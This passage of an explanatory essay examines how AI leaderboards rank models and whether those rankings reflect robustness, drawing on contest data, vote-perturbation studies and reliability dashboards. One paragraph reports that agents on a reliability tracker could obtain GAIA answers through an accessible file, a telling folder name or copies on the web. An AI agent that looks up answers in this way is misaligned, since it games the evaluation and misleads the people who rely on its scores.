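The selection is well documented, but there is little evidence that it was meant to flatter the models. Habit and convenience explain this case better than concealment. Most earlier benchmarks also used random splits, often where the data needed a different kind of split, and Erickson and colleagues openly chose the most common type of task as a starting point. The same project later produced BeyondArena, which tests models on later dates and new groups.

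### Eight researchers who distrust leaderboards

Weak demand may be another cause. For *The Trust Paradox*, Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026) interviewed eight computer science researchers (five doctoral students, a master's student and two postdoctoral researchers). Most deeply distrusted leaderboard rankings but still used them as a rough guide. Seven said they chose models mainly on recommendations from colleagues and other people they trusted. When asked what was missing from leaderboards, seven of the eight wanted information on cost, which was the most common request.

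Researchers who study language processing felt pressure to compare their work with the top-ranked models, while those in human–computer interaction, systems and privacy reported no such pressure. All of them preferred leaderboards based on people's votes to those based on fixed tests.

Some of these opinions may have formed during the interview. Five of the eight interviewees had known little or nothing about language-model leaderboards beforehand, and the interviewer showed everyone examples of the main types. Anyone who had never looked at a leaderboard is unlikely to have been relying on one.

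The participants were also academics recruited through one university, who can switch models if one disappoints them. A bank that has to justify rejecting an application might ask for stability figures first. The interviews suggest that some researchers care more about price than robustness, but are poor evidence of what regulated buyers want.

### Whether a rank carries over

A ranking based on accuracy might still be enough if the models at the top stayed there on new tasks. A 2025 contest based on AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks, gave mixed evidence on whether they do. It had one track for improving an agent's plans and another for improving how it carried them out. All teams used the same language model, Llama-3-70B. They could test their agents on 11 public scenarios, and the organisers then ran each team's best entry on 11 hidden ones involving new types of equipment.

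Patel, Shyalika and colleagues (2026), in *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge*, compared the two sets of scores:

| | Planning | Execution |
|---|---|---|
| Entries tested on hidden scenarios | 20 | 13 |
| Average public score | 54.0% | 54.5% |
| Average hidden score | 42.7% | 53.2% |
| Rank correlation between public and hidden scores | 0.69 | −0.13 |

For planning, teams with good public results also tended to do well on the hidden scenarios, although most scores fell. Part of that fall is expected because the comparison uses each team's best public result, and the best of many attempts is usually partly due to luck.

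The public ranking for execution did not visibly predict the hidden one. The public leader's score fell from 72.7% to 45.5% on the hidden scenarios, while two other teams' scores rose from 45.5% to 63.6%.

Patel, Shyalika and colleagues conclude that public scores carry "no signal" about hidden performance in execution, but 13 entries are too few to support that conclusion. Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the first paper, call the result only suggestive. They give a 95% confidence interval of about −0.64 to 0.45 for the correlation, so the true value could be moderately positive.

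The scores are also coarse. With 11 scenarios, 72.7% means eight successes and 45.5% means five. An agent that succeeds on 60% of such scenarios could easily solve eight in one set and five in another by chance. The 13 teams had only five different public scores, so many teams were tied. A contest with 200 hidden scenarios could have shown whether the execution ranking fails to carry over or whether the sets were too small.

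### A stable ranking and a stable model

The same contest shows how much a ranking can depend on its scoring rule. The organisers combined each team's scores as follows:

track score = 0.6 × public score + 0.3 × hidden score + 0.1 × text similarity

final score = 0.4 × planning + 0.6 × execution

The organisers mistakenly left text similarity on a scale from 0 to 1, while the other scores ran from 0 to 100, so it had almost no effect. The winner finished 0.23 points ahead of the runner-up. Either correcting the scale or giving the two tracks equal weight would have reversed their order. When Patel, Shyalika and colleagues tried 80 combinations of weights and scales, the official winner came first in only 44% of them.

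The runner-up scored higher than the winner on the hidden planning scenarios, 54.5% to 45.5%. A company buying an agent for new types of equipment might reasonably have preferred the runner-up.

Rankings based on votes can be just as close. Chatbot Arena's method gives each model a strength θ and assumes that model i beats model j with probability

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θᵢ − θⱼ)))

In *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) looked for the votes with the most influence on a leaderboard's ranking. In a set of 57,477 votes, removing five or reversing three changed which model ranked first.

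Those few votes were carefully chosen, and changing randomly chosen votes hardly affected the overall ranking. The result therefore suggests that someone could manipulate the ranking, and that the top two models were almost level. On average across several data sets, it took about 13 times as many changes to put one model ahead of another by more than the margin of error.

The way a leaderboard combines scores also affects how many of its tasks a developer must train a model on to move it to first place. Gordienko and colleagues calculated this number, assuming that the model then came top on each of those tasks. On a leaderboard with 24 tasks and 4,507 models, the median model needed 13 tasks if the leaderboard averaged the scores and 22 if it counted how often each model beat the others.

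None of this measures the stability of the models. Suppose two scorecards get 9,010 and 9,000 of the lender's 10,000 test loans right. Removing 11 loans that only the first got right would reverse their ranking, but neither scorecard's decisions would change.

A ranking can also be stable when results on individual files are not. Across 10,000 files, an agent with a 90% chance of handling any file correctly would almost always rank above one with a 60% chance, but if the better agent ran twice, one run would be right and the other wrong on about 18% of the files. A narrow confidence interval on a leaderboard therefore doesn't show that a model will give the same applicant the same result twice.

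### Leaderboards that measured more

Some leaderboards have included these properties. HELM, which Stanford University launched in 2022, scored 30 language models on seven measures, including accuracy, calibration and robustness. To test robustness, it added spelling mistakes and similar changes to questions, and used each model's worst result across the versions. Its later general leaderboards, HELM Lite and HELM Capabilities, focused on how well models perform tasks. Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues point out that HELM's measures don't cover how agents plan, use tools and work over several turns.

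RobustBench, launched in 2020, ranks image classifiers by their accuracy after an attacker has altered the images. In one of its main tests, the attacker may change each colour value by up to 8 steps on a 255-step scale. Entrants face the same standard set of attacks, so their scores are comparable. Agreement on a type of change makes this public ranking possible. However, RobustBench covers only image classifiers, and a high rank is little help to a hospital whose scans are blurred because patients move.

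COMPL-AI, released in 2024 by ETH Zurich, the Bulgarian institute INSAIT and the company LatticeFlow AI, turns the requirements of the EU's AI Act into tests for language models. The tests include altered questions and checks for self-contradiction. Its developers first applied it to 12 models. Of the three, it is the closest to what a regulated buyer needs. However, it is based on the researchers' own reading of the law, and a good score doesn't give a provider the legal presumption of compliance that an official European standard would.

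The medical leaderboard MedBench tests robustness with a simple method that other leaderboards could copy. *Performance Gaps and Optimization Strategies in Chinese Medical Large Language Models* describes how it presents each multiple-choice question five times, with the right answer in a different position each time. Accuracy is the share of all versions answered correctly, and robustness is the share of questions given the same answer in every version. A model that gets four of the five versions of every question right has an accuracy of 80% and a robustness of zero. A model that gets every version right for 80% of the questions and every version wrong for the rest has the same accuracy, but its robustness is at least 80%.

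Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the dashboard based on Rabanser and colleagues' protocol, is the most detailed of these efforts. It gives 15 agents separate scores for repeated runs, reworded instructions, failing tools and several other tests. The most accurate agent, at 80.0%, ranks only third for overall reliability, behind an agent with 74.6% accuracy. The least accurate agent, at 16.7%, scores 0.80 for outcome consistency, higher than most of the others, largely because it fails consistently.

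The dashboard has needed corrections as well as new results. The Princeton team found three ways agents could get the answers to GAIA tasks: a file in a folder they could open, a folder name that revealed which benchmark they were taking, and copies of the answers on the web. Agents also failed every task involving a certain type of spreadsheet because the test software lacked a component. Such faults affect reliability scores as well as accuracy, because an agent that looks up an answer can appear perfectly consistent. The team fixed these faults for the final version of the study.

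Rabanser and colleagues plan to follow the dashboard with a "reliability index" for agents. The same team has paused its main leaderboard, so even a well-supported university group seems to have trouble keeping both up to date.

### Private validation or public figures

A lender could reasonably argue that these tests don't belong on public leaderboards. It has to validate a model on its own applicants anyway, and a public robustness score may be a poor guide to how the model performs on them. Performance can differ greatly between uses. In the industrial benchmark mentioned above, success fell from 84.1% on tasks about bearings to 42.7% on the same kind of tasks about motors. A bank might find a similar gap between mortgages and credit cards, but only by testing the model on its own files.

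Private tests also stay useful for longer. Once a leaderboard publishes its altered questions, developers can train models on them, and a good score may reflect only that training.

The main reply is that a buyer has to choose which models to validate. A lender considering 20 agents can't afford a full private study of each, and a small lender may not have the staff for even one. If vendors supply their own figures, one vendor may count any change in wording as a different answer, while another counts only changed decisions. A lender can't compare their results unless someone applies the same test to both models.

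Both arguments are persuasive, but for different properties. Stability on reruns suits a public leaderboard best, because testing it needs no special data and the same definition works for almost any use. A few generic changes, such as typing errors and reordered options, also suit a first comparison. An agent that fails those is a poor candidate for a lender's more expensive tests, although one that passes may still fail on the lender's own documents.

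Extrapolation and stability under retraining depend much more on the user's data. If a lender retrains a model every month on its own loans, public results from other datasets can show which types of model tend to be unstable, but not how many of its decisions will change. Public tests on later dates and new regions can also help the lender choose a type of model, but to test its own model's extrapolation it has to hold out its own recent loans or one of its regions.

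Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues want leaderboards to rank agents partly by how well their position holds up on held-out tasks, new equipment and altered requests. They have not yet tested the proposal or settled how much weight each part should have. The score would let buyers compare agents, but it would again combine several properties into one number, so a leaderboard using it would also need to publish the separate results.

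An independent body could make it harder for developers to train on the tests by keeping the altered questions secret and replacing them regularly. The AssetOpsBench organisers did the first of these by using hidden scenarios. Buyers would have to trust the body to choose sensible changes and check that the changes don't alter the right answers, so it should publish its method and a sample of retired questions.
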